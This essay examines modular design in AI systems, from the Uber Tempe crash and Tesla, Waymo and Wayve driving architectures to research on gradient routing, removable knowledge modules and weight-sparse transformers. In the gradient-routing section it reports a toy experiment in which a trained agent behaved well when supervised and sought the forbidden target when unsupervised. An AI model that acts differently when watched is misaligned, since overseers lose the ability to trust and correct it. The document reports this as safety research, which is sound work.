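| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
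| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and begins to slow gently |

Whenever the perception stage changed an object's label, the prediction stage stopped using its tracking history, so each new label made the software treat Herzberg as a new object with no record of movement. When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software combined that history with the wrong goal and predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, but if the prediction stage had kept her successive positions, they would probably have shown that she was walking into the car's lane, whatever the label.

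The software defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. When it detected one, it held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If the car could still avoid a collision after that second, it braked as hard as its limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

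The lost tracking history probably did more harm than the one-second delay, which has attracted much of the blame. At 72 km/h, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's own braking limits, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before reaching the pedestrian. By then the sensors had been detecting her for 3.5 seconds, but the software recognised the emergency only when she was about 22 metres away. Even without the delay, the car would have hit her at roughly 50 to 55 km/h, rather than the actual 63 km/h, because of the limit on how quickly braking could build up.

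The operator was supposed to be the main protection in an emergency, but she was looking down at her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

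It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. Less than five months earlier, according to Fortune, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The software gave the remaining operator no warning when it began holding back the brakes. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

### How the stages helped and harmed

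Separate stages made the failure unusually easy to trace. Investigators could read the label, the predicted path and the plan at each moment, and find the rule that discarded the history. The separation also let Uber fix the fault within the prediction stage, so that an object keeps its history when its label changes. Uber told investigators that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

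The same division helped cause the crash. The perception stage passed on a label that it kept changing, and the prediction stage treated each change as a new object. Parnas had warned against making each processing step a module, and this interface had the weakness he described, because prediction depended on how steadily perception assigned labels. The crash was only partly one of Leveson's component interaction accidents, since the labels themselves were wrong. The software reported no sensor or system faults during the trip.

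Testing each stage alone would probably have missed the problem. A perception test could score each label without measuring how often the labels changed, and a prediction test could use only objects whose labels stayed the same. Engineers needed to test the two stages together on a person who was hard for the perception stage to classify.

### Why developers merged the stages

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained in a 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, why the company gave up separate stages. He acknowledged that they had been much easier to debug, but said that the interface between perception and planning was poorly defined and lost information, and that it was hard to carry uncertainty from one stage to the next. A list of objects may record a pedestrian's position and speed but omit that she is looking at her phone, or that a parked van hides half the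 pavement, so the planning stage cannot use those details.

Mistakes also compound from one stage to the next. In Tempe, a wrong label led to a wrong predicted path, which made an unsafe plan look safe. Training each stage separately can make this worse, because a perception score may count a missed parked car as heavily as a missed child in the road. Training all the stages together lets engineers adjust perception according to its effect on the driving.

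Elluswamy's third reason was that good driving is hard to write down. In one of his examples, a puddle covers the car's lane, and the only way around it is through the oncoming lane. A programmer would have to assign one penalty to driving through the water and another to crossing the line, and the right balance depends on how far ahead the road is visibly clear. In another, the car waits for the last of several chickens to cross the road. In a third, geese are standing still, so the car backs up and goes around them. Each case is easy to program once somebody has thought of it. Tesla chose to show these clips, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how often the network gets such cases right.

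Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs robotaxis. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes early systems with one model to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another for traffic lights, and calls the result "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. DEC's engineers had similar trouble maintaining XCON's rules.

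Training a single network has its own difficulties. Thirty seconds of video from Tesla's cameras can amount to about two billion tokens (the pieces into which the network divides its input), which the network must reduce to a steering command and an acceleration. With so much input, it can easily learn a coincidence instead of a cause. Elluswamy also warned that a network can match recordings of human driving very closely and still drive badly. A recording doesn't react to the network's mistakes, but on the road each small error puts the car in a slightly less familiar position, where the next error is more likely. Errors can therefore still build up over time, even after developers merge the stages and remove the fixed interfaces where they used to accumulate. Tesla and Waymo both use simulators in which the surroundings respond to the car.

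### Tesla, Wayve and Waymo in late 2026

Tesla's network turns camera video and other sensor data directly into the next driving action. It can also output the objects around the car, the road's edges, or an answer in ordinary language about why it made a decision. Elluswamy said these outputs help engineers interpret the system and provide some guarantees about its safety, but he called them auxiliary because only the driving commands ultimately matter. In the Uber car, perception had to pass its labels to prediction, so the labels influenced the driving. Tesla's network, however, could draw a pedestrian correctly on a display and still steer as if she weren't there. Its explanations in words are also weaker evidence of how it reached a decision than MYCIN's, which were printouts of steps the program had taken.

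Tesla began releasing v15, the latest version of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD), to customers in November 2026. Its Reality View display shows the surrounding street and the car's planned turns and parking spots. *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that a model with a billion parameters generates this view as video. The display may help a driver anticipate the car's next move, but a generated picture of the street is not an independent check on what the cameras detected. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports that FSD, Tesla's robotaxis and its humanoid robots now share one component for interpreting images. A blind spot in that component could affect all three.

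Wayve, a British company, also trains one large network to turn sensor data into motion. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, does not think more data alone will make it safe. He says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the system must be safe by design and that this affects the architecture. Wayve's diagram of its network includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* found no details of how it works. Wayve has separately described an emergency reflex that can draw on additional kinds of sensor. The reflex could become a useful independent safeguard, but only if it can act when the main network is wrong.

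Waymo has kept more of the modular structure. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three parts of Waymo's system. A fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects. A slower vision-language model, which interprets images using knowledge learned partly from text, handles unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a third part, which predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. Waymo trains the three parts together, and they exchange learned numerical representations as well as human-readable descriptions of objects and road layouts. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained and doesn't rule out modules.

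Waymo's engineers can therefore check whether the fast part has found every object in a scene, but they cannot be sure that the rest of the system uses only that list of objects, because it also receives the learned numbers. Waymo's parts are easier to inspect than Tesla's single network but, like the paired robot models that companies trained together, probably not easy to replace one at a time.

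In Waymo's system, a separate validation layer checks each path before the car follows it and can reject one that breaks a physical limit or a traffic law. This resembles the run-time assurance that protected the X-62A, but differs in two ways. Waymo's checker is partly learned, so engineers cannot verify it as thoroughly as a short program. And in Waymo's 2025 description, the component that proposes the path also produces signals for validating it. If that component fails to detect a cyclist, it could propose a path through her and also leave her out of the information it sends the checker. Waymo calls the layer independent, but its published descriptions do not show how much of the layer's information comes from other sources.

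| | Tesla | Wayve | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving network | One network from sensor data to driving commands | One network from sensor data to motion | Three large parts trained together |
| Readable intermediate outputs | Available, but the driving does not depend on them | Planned path on a passenger screen | Objects and road layout, passed on with learned numbers |
| Separate checker | None in Elluswamy's description | A safety subsystem with few public details | A partly learned layer that can reject a path |
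| Person in the driving seat | A supervising driver in customers' cars, nobody in the Cybercab | A licensed driver in London | Nobody |

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, its two-seat robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals. Wayve and Uber started carrying passengers in London on the same day, with a licensed driver ready to intervene. Nordqvist (2026), in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*, reports that the city's transport authority had approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial.

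Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo's view deserves weight because it has tried these systems. But it did not publish the comparison behind this conclusion, and, as Axios points out, it has 15 years of work on sensors, maps and testing to defend against cheaper rivals.

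### A safe following distance

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a much simpler kind of check called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out that no car can be absolutely safe, since a car boxed in by others cannot stop one of them from hitting it. It therefore defines a careful driver's duties to other people in rules precise enough to check. The rules also had to let the car drive usefully, because a car that never affected anyone else's movements would block traffic.

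The best-known rule sets the gap a car must keep behind the one in front. It assumes the worst within stated limits. The lead car brakes as hard as it can, while the following car speeds up throughout its reaction time and then brakes only moderately. Let v be the following car's speed, u the lead car's speed, t the reaction time and a the greatest acceleration. Let b be the least braking that the following car will apply and B the greatest braking of the lead car. The minimum gap is

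vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B.

The first two terms are the distance the following car covers while reacting. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the lead car covers before it stops.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, about the speed of the Uber car in Tempe. The reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², the following car brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² or less.

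1. While reacting, the following car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s.
2. It then needs 21² ÷ (2 × 4) = 55.125 metres to stop.
3. The lead car stops in 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres.
4. The minimum gap is 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres, or about 40 metres.

At 20 m/s, the required gap of about 40 metres equals two seconds, which many human drivers learn as a rule of thumb. The gap depends heavily on the braking assumed. If engineers could count on the following car to brake at 8 m/s², like the car ahead, it would shrink to about 13 metres, but the guarantee would fail on a wet road where the tyres couldn't brake that hard.

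*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes the aim as rules that are mathematically proven to guarantee collision avoidance. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) fits such rules into the Simplex design, where the minimum gap determines when the car switches to a simple braking controller as a fallback.

But the proof assumes that the monitor has the correct gap and speeds for both vehicles, and it guarantees nothing if perception gets one of them wrong. If the vehicle ahead is a stationary lorry and perception reports that it is moving at 20 m/s, the formula still gives a minimum gap of 40 metres, because it includes 25 metres that the lorry would supposedly cover while braking. The true minimum is about 65 metres. The car therefore begins its response 25 metres too late and, under the same worst-case assumptions, hits the lorry at about 51 km/h.

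In Tempe, a following-distance monitor would also have failed if it relied on the same perception and prediction stages, because they placed Herzberg outside the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before the impact. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains that an RSS proof also generally requires other road users to meet certain constraints. A driver who swerves into the gap can violate those constraints.

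Another problem is that a network without separate stages may not output the position or speed of the car ahead. Engineers can add an output for this information or give the monitor its own sensors and perception. Separate sensors and perception cost more but protect much better against a common-cause failure.

### Crashes, miles and investigations

Waymo publishes far more useful crash data than its rivals. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated and 82% fewer with any reported injury. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

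Waymo's safety website reports 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, while *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives 45. Either figure implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. Because three is such a small count, the long-run reduction could be anywhere from roughly 80% to 99%. The larger counts for airbag crashes also support a reduction, with about 67 where human drivers would have had about 373.

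This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers in those areas, even though Waymo did the analysis itself. But it can't separate the effect of the modular parts of the design from the effects of lidar, radar and detailed maps, because nobody has run the same cars with a single network for comparison.

The figures also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 and reported no collisions. On 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles.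 Most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo said it had finished installing the corrected software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

Later that month California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. It said that three had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later Waymo filed two recalls (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*), one over closed freeway lanes and the other over junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, though another count is 3,871. Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars in June over freeway construction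 zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

In August, Waymo used a police officer's hand signals as its example of a scene that a vision-language model helps its cars handle. Three months later, it was recalling the cars because they failed to stay stopped for such signals. The validation layer is supposed to enforce traffic law, but it can do so only if its rules cover the situation and it receives information about the officer's signal or the flashing lights.

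Tesla's record is harder to interpret because the public figures lack comparable mileage. Tesla claims that v15 makes critical interventions, in which a human has to take over, 25 times less frequent. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, points out that Tesla gave no starting figure. An outside estimate cited by Faisal works out to about 50,000 miles between critical interventions. That figure cannot be compared with Waymo's crash rate, because most interventions do not prevent a crash.

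NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that involved driver assistance, according to *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026). The latest at the time followed a June 2026 crash into a house in Texas that killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more deadly crashes and says federal records are so heavily redacted that the public can learn little from them. These counts combine FSD with Autopilot, an older and simpler system, and a human driver was supposed to supervise both. They are reason for concern, but they don't show whether Tesla's single network is safer or more dangerous than a system with separate stages.

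Two NHTSA inquiries directly concern Tesla's robotaxis. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened on the day the Cybercab entered service, to examine how Tesla had certified a car without manual controls. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) followed in October, after a petitioner submitted video of alleged speeding. NHTSA will use that inquiry to decide whether to grant the petition, and it has not found a defect.

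| Property | Uber's stages in 2018 | Waymo in 2026 | Tesla in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable intermediate results | Strong: labels, paths and plans | Partial: objects pass alongside learned numbers | Weak: readable outputs need not affect the driving |
| Part-by-part testing | Partial: possible, but blind to the fault between stages | Partial: engineers can test object detection | Weak: only the whole system drives |
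| Fault containment | Weak: a wrong label misled every later stage | Partial: a checker can reject a path but may share its errors | Weak: no separate barrier in Tesla's description |
| Local repair | Good: Uber changed how prediction uses history | In doubt: NHTSA is examining the school bus repair | Weak: retraining can change any behaviour |
| Limited authority | Weak: Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking | Good if the checker's information is right | Weak in the Cybercab, better with an attentive driver |
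| Traceable failure | Strong: investigators found the rule responsible | Partial: some of the steps are readable | Partial: engineers can replay a drive, but the cause is spread through the network |

### What the safety standards require

The four main standards require evidence that is much easier to produce when some part of a car's driving system is separate, though none of them requires separate perception, prediction and planning stages.

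ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a failed sensor or a programming error. Engineers list the hazards and rate each by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could avoid the harm. Hazards rate worse on the last measure in a car without a steering wheel, because its passengers cannot take over. The most dangerous hazards get the strictest level, ASIL D, which calls for very thorough design and testing. Some of the recommended tests suit neural networks poorly. Engineers normally measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, but processing a single image can run nearly all of a network's code and reveal almost nothing about how the network will respond to the next image.

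The standard allows engineers to divide a strict requirement between parts that are sufficiently independent. They can assign the strictest level to a small checker and a much lower one to the driving network, as in run-time assurance. A checker that relies on the network's output to perceive the road isn't independent, so it counts little towards meeting the requirement. Even Wayve divides its system for this purpose, and its job advertisement for a safety engineer lists analyzing hazards, deciding on decomposition and deriving software requirements among the duties.

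ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. The Tempe crash falls largely under this standard, since every sensor worked and the software ran as written. Engineers look for conditions that expose a weakness in the design, such as a person pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk, and must also argue that few such conditions remain undiscovered. When the system has separate stages, they can ask what would confuse perception and then what prediction would do with the faulty output. If it is a single network, they have to search through the behaviour of the whole car, in simulation and on the road, with less guidance about where to look.

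ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the other two to machine learning. Engineers following it derive safety requirements for the learned part, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and keep monitoring the system in use. For an object detector, a requirement might limit how often it misses a pedestrian within 50 metres. A network that maps images directly to steering doesn't output detections, so the requirement must apply to what the car does, such as how often it fails to yield. Engineers then need far more varied tests, because yielding depends on speed, road layout and other road users' movements as well as on detection.

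UL 4600 accommodates a single network most readily. It requires an independently assessed safety case for the whole vehicle and its operation, but leaves the choice of technology to the developer. The developer must also track measures of safety after launch and revise the safety case when the results contradict it. A company can use crash statistics as part of its evidence, but Waymo collected its 220 million miles over years in which it kept retraining and replacing the software. After each update, engineers have to argue that the earlier miles still apply, which is easier if they changed one part and can show that the others are unchanged.

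## Attempts to build separable parts into neural networks

After the Tempe crash, investigators could read the car's labels and predicted paths because Uber's engineers had designed stages that produced them. A single network has no such stages, but training might still divide it into parts that engineers could find and use. Simon's near-decomposability suggests looking for groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak connections to the rest of the network. Researchers have found a little of this structure in ordinary networks, and since 2024 several teams have tried to build in more of it during training.

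### Why one neuron does several jobs

A neuron in a network multiplies each input by an adjustable number, called a weight, adds the results and passes on a signal. A "feature" is any property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a sentence is in French. The tidiest arrangement would give each feature its own neurons.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes an experiment in which a small network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 numbers. With two neurons dedicated to each number, it could handle only 20. But when most of the numbers were usually zero, the trained network represented more numbers than it had neurons by using each neuron for several numbers. This sharing is called superposition.

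Simple geometry shows why it works. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents three features as arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart on a plane whose coordinates are the two neurons' signals. If only feature A is present, a reading along A's arrow gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. If A and B are both present, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength. But if each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, A and B appear together in only one input in 10,000, so the network saves a neuron and rarely makes this error.

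Sharing neurons among features helps a network predict but makes it harder to repair. An engineer who deletes a neuron to remove one feature also damages the others that share it. Many neurons in the toy networks had one main feature and several weaker ones, so even a correct label for a neuron would leave out part of what it does.

### Looking for clusters

Neurons could share features and still fall into larger groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats a network as a set of neurons joined by links, where each link's strength is the absolute value of its weight. An algorithm sorted the neurons into 12 groups, and the researchers added up the share of each group's link strength that led outside the group. This total, the normalised cut, is 0 if the groups are completely separate and 12 if every link leads out of its group. Before training, their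 simplest networks scored 10.2 to 10.4, so an average of about 86% of a group's link strength led outside it.

Training usually lowered the score. But a few large weights can make any network look clustered, so Filan and colleagues also compared each network with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. Large networks trained to label photographs were reliably more clustered than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. Smaller image networks gave mixed results. In an earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), every network trained on pictures of clothing was more clustered than all 320 of its shuffled copies. Of the ten networks trained on small colour photographs, only one was more clustered than all its shuffled copies, and five were less clustered than all of theirs.

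So training often leaves some structure, but a network can be more clustered than its shuffled copies and still have most of its connection strength between groups, which falls well short of near-decomposability. The measure also uses only the weights, so it can't show whether a group has a function that anyone could describe.

### Experts without specialities

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a learned router sends each token to a few of them. This lets the model store a lot of knowledge without running all its parameters on every token. The name "expert" suggests that each network specializes in a subject. If one expert held the model's knowledge of virology and another its knowledge of cooking, a developer could release the model without the virology expert.

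Early studies of multilingual models found experts that mainly served particular languages. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), however, argues that specialisation by subject is mostly an illusion, and cites evidence that routing matches human subject categories only weakly. *RouterInterp* (2026) offers a more precise account, called superposed specialisation, in which an expert specialises in a collection of unrelated narrow topics. Individual neurons pose the same problem, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated features.

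*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) gives slight evidence that experts do specialize by subject. It counts the neurons that matter for exactly one subject and finds that every subject is over-represented among these neurons in some experts. Those experts could still be very mixed. If medical neurons were 10% of single-subject neurons overall and 20% in one expert, medicine would be over-represented twofold in that expert, but 80% of its single-subject neurons would still serve other subjects.

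Even if the experts were neatly divided by subject, they would be poorly isolated, because they all read from and add to the same running list of numbers, much as XCON's rules all changed one working memory. Ordinary training also doesn't prevent several experts from learning the same dangerous fact, so removing one expert doesn't guarantee that the model loses that fact.

### Choosing where knowledge goes

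Knowledge spreads through a network because of how training works. For each example, the training program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which to adjust each weight to reduce the error. Normally every example adjusts nearly every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed this step:

1. Developers label some of the training data, for example as virology, and reserve a region of the network for it.
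2. The network processes each example in the usual way.
3. For labelled examples, the training program multiplies the gradient by a mask, which is typically 1 inside the reserved region and 0 in the places the developers want to protect.
4. After training, the developers delete the region.

In a simple demonstration, a network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, and the researchers routed the digits 0–4 to one half of those numbers and 5–9 to the other. They then trained a separate network to rebuild every picture from the second half alone. That network could redraw 5–9, but for the lower digits it produced nearly the same blur each time.

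Labels for real training data are always incomplete, so the most useful finding is an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. When they routed only the word "California" to one number inside a language model, the words most closely aligned with that number after training included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. Their explanation is that once a region begins to handle a subject, it also reduces the error on related unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. In tests on a model with 28 million weights, gradient routing removed a topic more thoroughly than filtering out the labelled stories whenever some labels were missing, but filtering was the most robust method when the labels were complete.

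In a model with 700 million weights, researchers routed 20 virology-related tokens to a small region and then deleted that region. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, rose by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary text. Brief retraining on ordinary text reversed most of this damage. After further training on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text, but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

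Cloud and colleagues also tried routing behaviour instead of knowledge. They wanted an agent on a five-by-five grid to walk to a diamond rather than a ghost. They could check where it went only some of the time, and the agent could detect which squares they were able to check. When trained with ordinary rewards, it avoided ghosts under supervision and sought out nearby ones when unsupervised. Gradient routing put the two behaviours in separate modules, so the researchers could run the diamond module alone. This worked fairly well even when they could check only 1% of squares. This was a toy experiment with two goals that were easy to tell apart, but it suggests a use for separable parts that filtering data cannot match.

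### Making removal last

Unlearning methods that edit a finished model tend to hide knowledge rather than destroy it, so a little retraining brings it back. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested whether routed knowledge was harder to recover. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and confined biology knowledge to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block. They switched those parts off during training on some of the non-biology text, so the rest of the model learned to work without them.

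After the region was deleted, the model needed 350 steps of retraining, or 92 million tokens of biology, to return to the level of an ordinary model. A model that had unlearned biology after training needed only 50 steps. A model that had never seen the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 350, so deletion worked about as well as strict filtering. The model with the deleted region also lost some general knowledge, about as much as if it had been trained with 5% less computation.

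In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) made the removable units far smaller. They could remove any one of about six million Wikipedia articles from a model with a billion weights. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 more, and each article's title determined a random selection of 100 from the pool. Switching off an article's selection removed facts found only in that article and left facts that other articles also contained, much as retraining without the article would have done. Standard unlearning damaged both kinds of fact at a similar rate. In a test on the Harry Potter books, the removal withstood a retraining attack that reversed standard unlearning in fewer than ten steps, and the model matched an ordinary one on general language tests.

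These units overlap, though. Each pool neuron is used for about 75,000 articles, and the scheme works because two articles share only one or two neurons per layer on average. Engineers can withhold an article's neuron selection without changing the weights, but anyone who steals the file still gets the knowledge. If they permanently set the neurons to zero instead, removing 80 articles would zero about 63% of the pool.

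The largest test of removable parts so far is GRAM, from AE Studio and Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which puts several small modules beside a large core in every layer. During training, virology text runs through both the core and the virology module. It always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time. A developer can then serve the full model to a vetted laboratory and switch the module off for everyone else.

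They scored each model by comparing it with an ordinary one. A score of 0.77 means the model predicts the text as well as the ordinary model did after 77% of its training. The table gives results for a small model trained on children's stories, where the removable abilities are four story topics.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
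| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate models that never saw the removed topics | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM did about as well as separate models, with one training run instead of five. But it still scored 0.77 on the removed topics, so "removed" overstates the result. Even models that had never seen those topics averaged 0.78 on them, because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens from stories about other things.

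The more the modules share with the core, the less cleanly they separate. When text on a removable topic never adjusted the core, scores were 0.88 on kept topics and 0.69 on removed ones. When that text always adjusted the core, the scores rose to 1.04 and 0.89. The 2016 robot arms involved the same trade-off, since joint training improved performance but blurred the boundary between modules.

Roland and colleagues then used real text on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, plus code in the programming language Lisp. They trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. The gap between kept and removed abilities widened as the models grew, which is encouraging, though they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. With half the labels missing, GRAM cut ability in the removed subjects to 0.60, while filtering cut it only to 0.85. Modules also worked in combination,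 so a single model with four modules has 16 possible versions.

The obvious worry is that a model good at general biology may be able to work out much of virology. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate abilities that depend on each other. They also haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Shilov and colleagues expect that users could supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, and an agent with web search could presumably look it up. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

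### Networks with most of the connections missing

Gradient routing determines where knowledge goes, but the contents of a module remain as unreadable as any other part of the network. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, attacked superposition directly by training language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. After every training step they kept only the largest weights, and they tightened the limit as training went on, until about one weight in 1,000 survived in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections has less room for unrelated jobs. (A mixture-of-experts model is sparse in a different sense, since it runs only some of its experts at a time but nearly all their weights are nonzero.)

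They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks. For each task they removed as much of the network as they could while it still performed well, and called what was left the circuit. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models of equal ability.

One circuit closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another registers whether the mark was single or double. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal. The complete circuit has nine connections.

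Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. When they tested this, the model failed as predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers found this fault by reading the mechanism before they had seen the model fail, whereas the Tempe investigators could do so only after the failure.

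Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so a training run that took one day would take between three months and almost three years. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match frontier models in ability. Leo Gao writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that training models to be interpretable is a downside he accepts to get clean circuits, which he wants mainly for study.

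The circuits may also be less faithful to the full model than they look. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the smaller circuits on most of his tasks, then applied a similar pruning method to a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. Some nodes also played different roles in the circuit and in the full model. As Drori points out, this is a fault in the pruning, and it doesn't show that sparse training fails. The bracket prediction also held in the full model, which is better evidence of faithfulness than a small circuit's high accuracy.

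Later work has strengthened the evidence, but the networks are not much larger. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The networks in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) have five layers and were trained on children's stories. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still puts the practical limit at tens of millions of nonzero weights.

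### Reading structure and engineering it

Other researchers leave training unchanged and look for structure in finished models, which takes far less compute. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons can be as good a starting point for tracing circuits as the features researchers usually extract first. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) traces particular abilities to particular attention heads and shows that disabling those heads harms the abilities. It also cites earlier work in which editing the weights linked to a function was not always the best way to change the model's behaviour.

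Structure found in a finished model may help explain a failure, but engineers can't design around it, because the next training run may put the same ability somewhere else. Gradient routing sets the location in advance. Weight-sparse training falls in between, since it forces the network to be simple but doesn't specify what each part will do. The table shows which of the six safety properties each approach would restore if it worked at the scale of the best current models.

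| Approach | Properties it would restore | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading circuits in ordinary models | Traceable failure, in part | Any boundary that survives retraining |
| Weight-sparse training | Readable intermediate results and traceable failure | Limits on what a part can affect |
| Removable articles | Local repair, by deleting a bad source | Repairs to skills that many sources taught |
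| Gradient routing and GRAM | Limited authority and local repair, both in part | A readable account of what a module does |

GRAM only partly limits a model's authority because it removes knowledge but leaves permissions unchanged. Without its virology module, a model should be worse at virology whatever a user types, but it can still send any email or run any program that its tools allow. Testing a model part by part would also remain difficult. Developers could test all 16 versions of a four-module model, but a 20-module model would have more than a million, so developers would have to rely on evidence that the modules don't interfere with one another.

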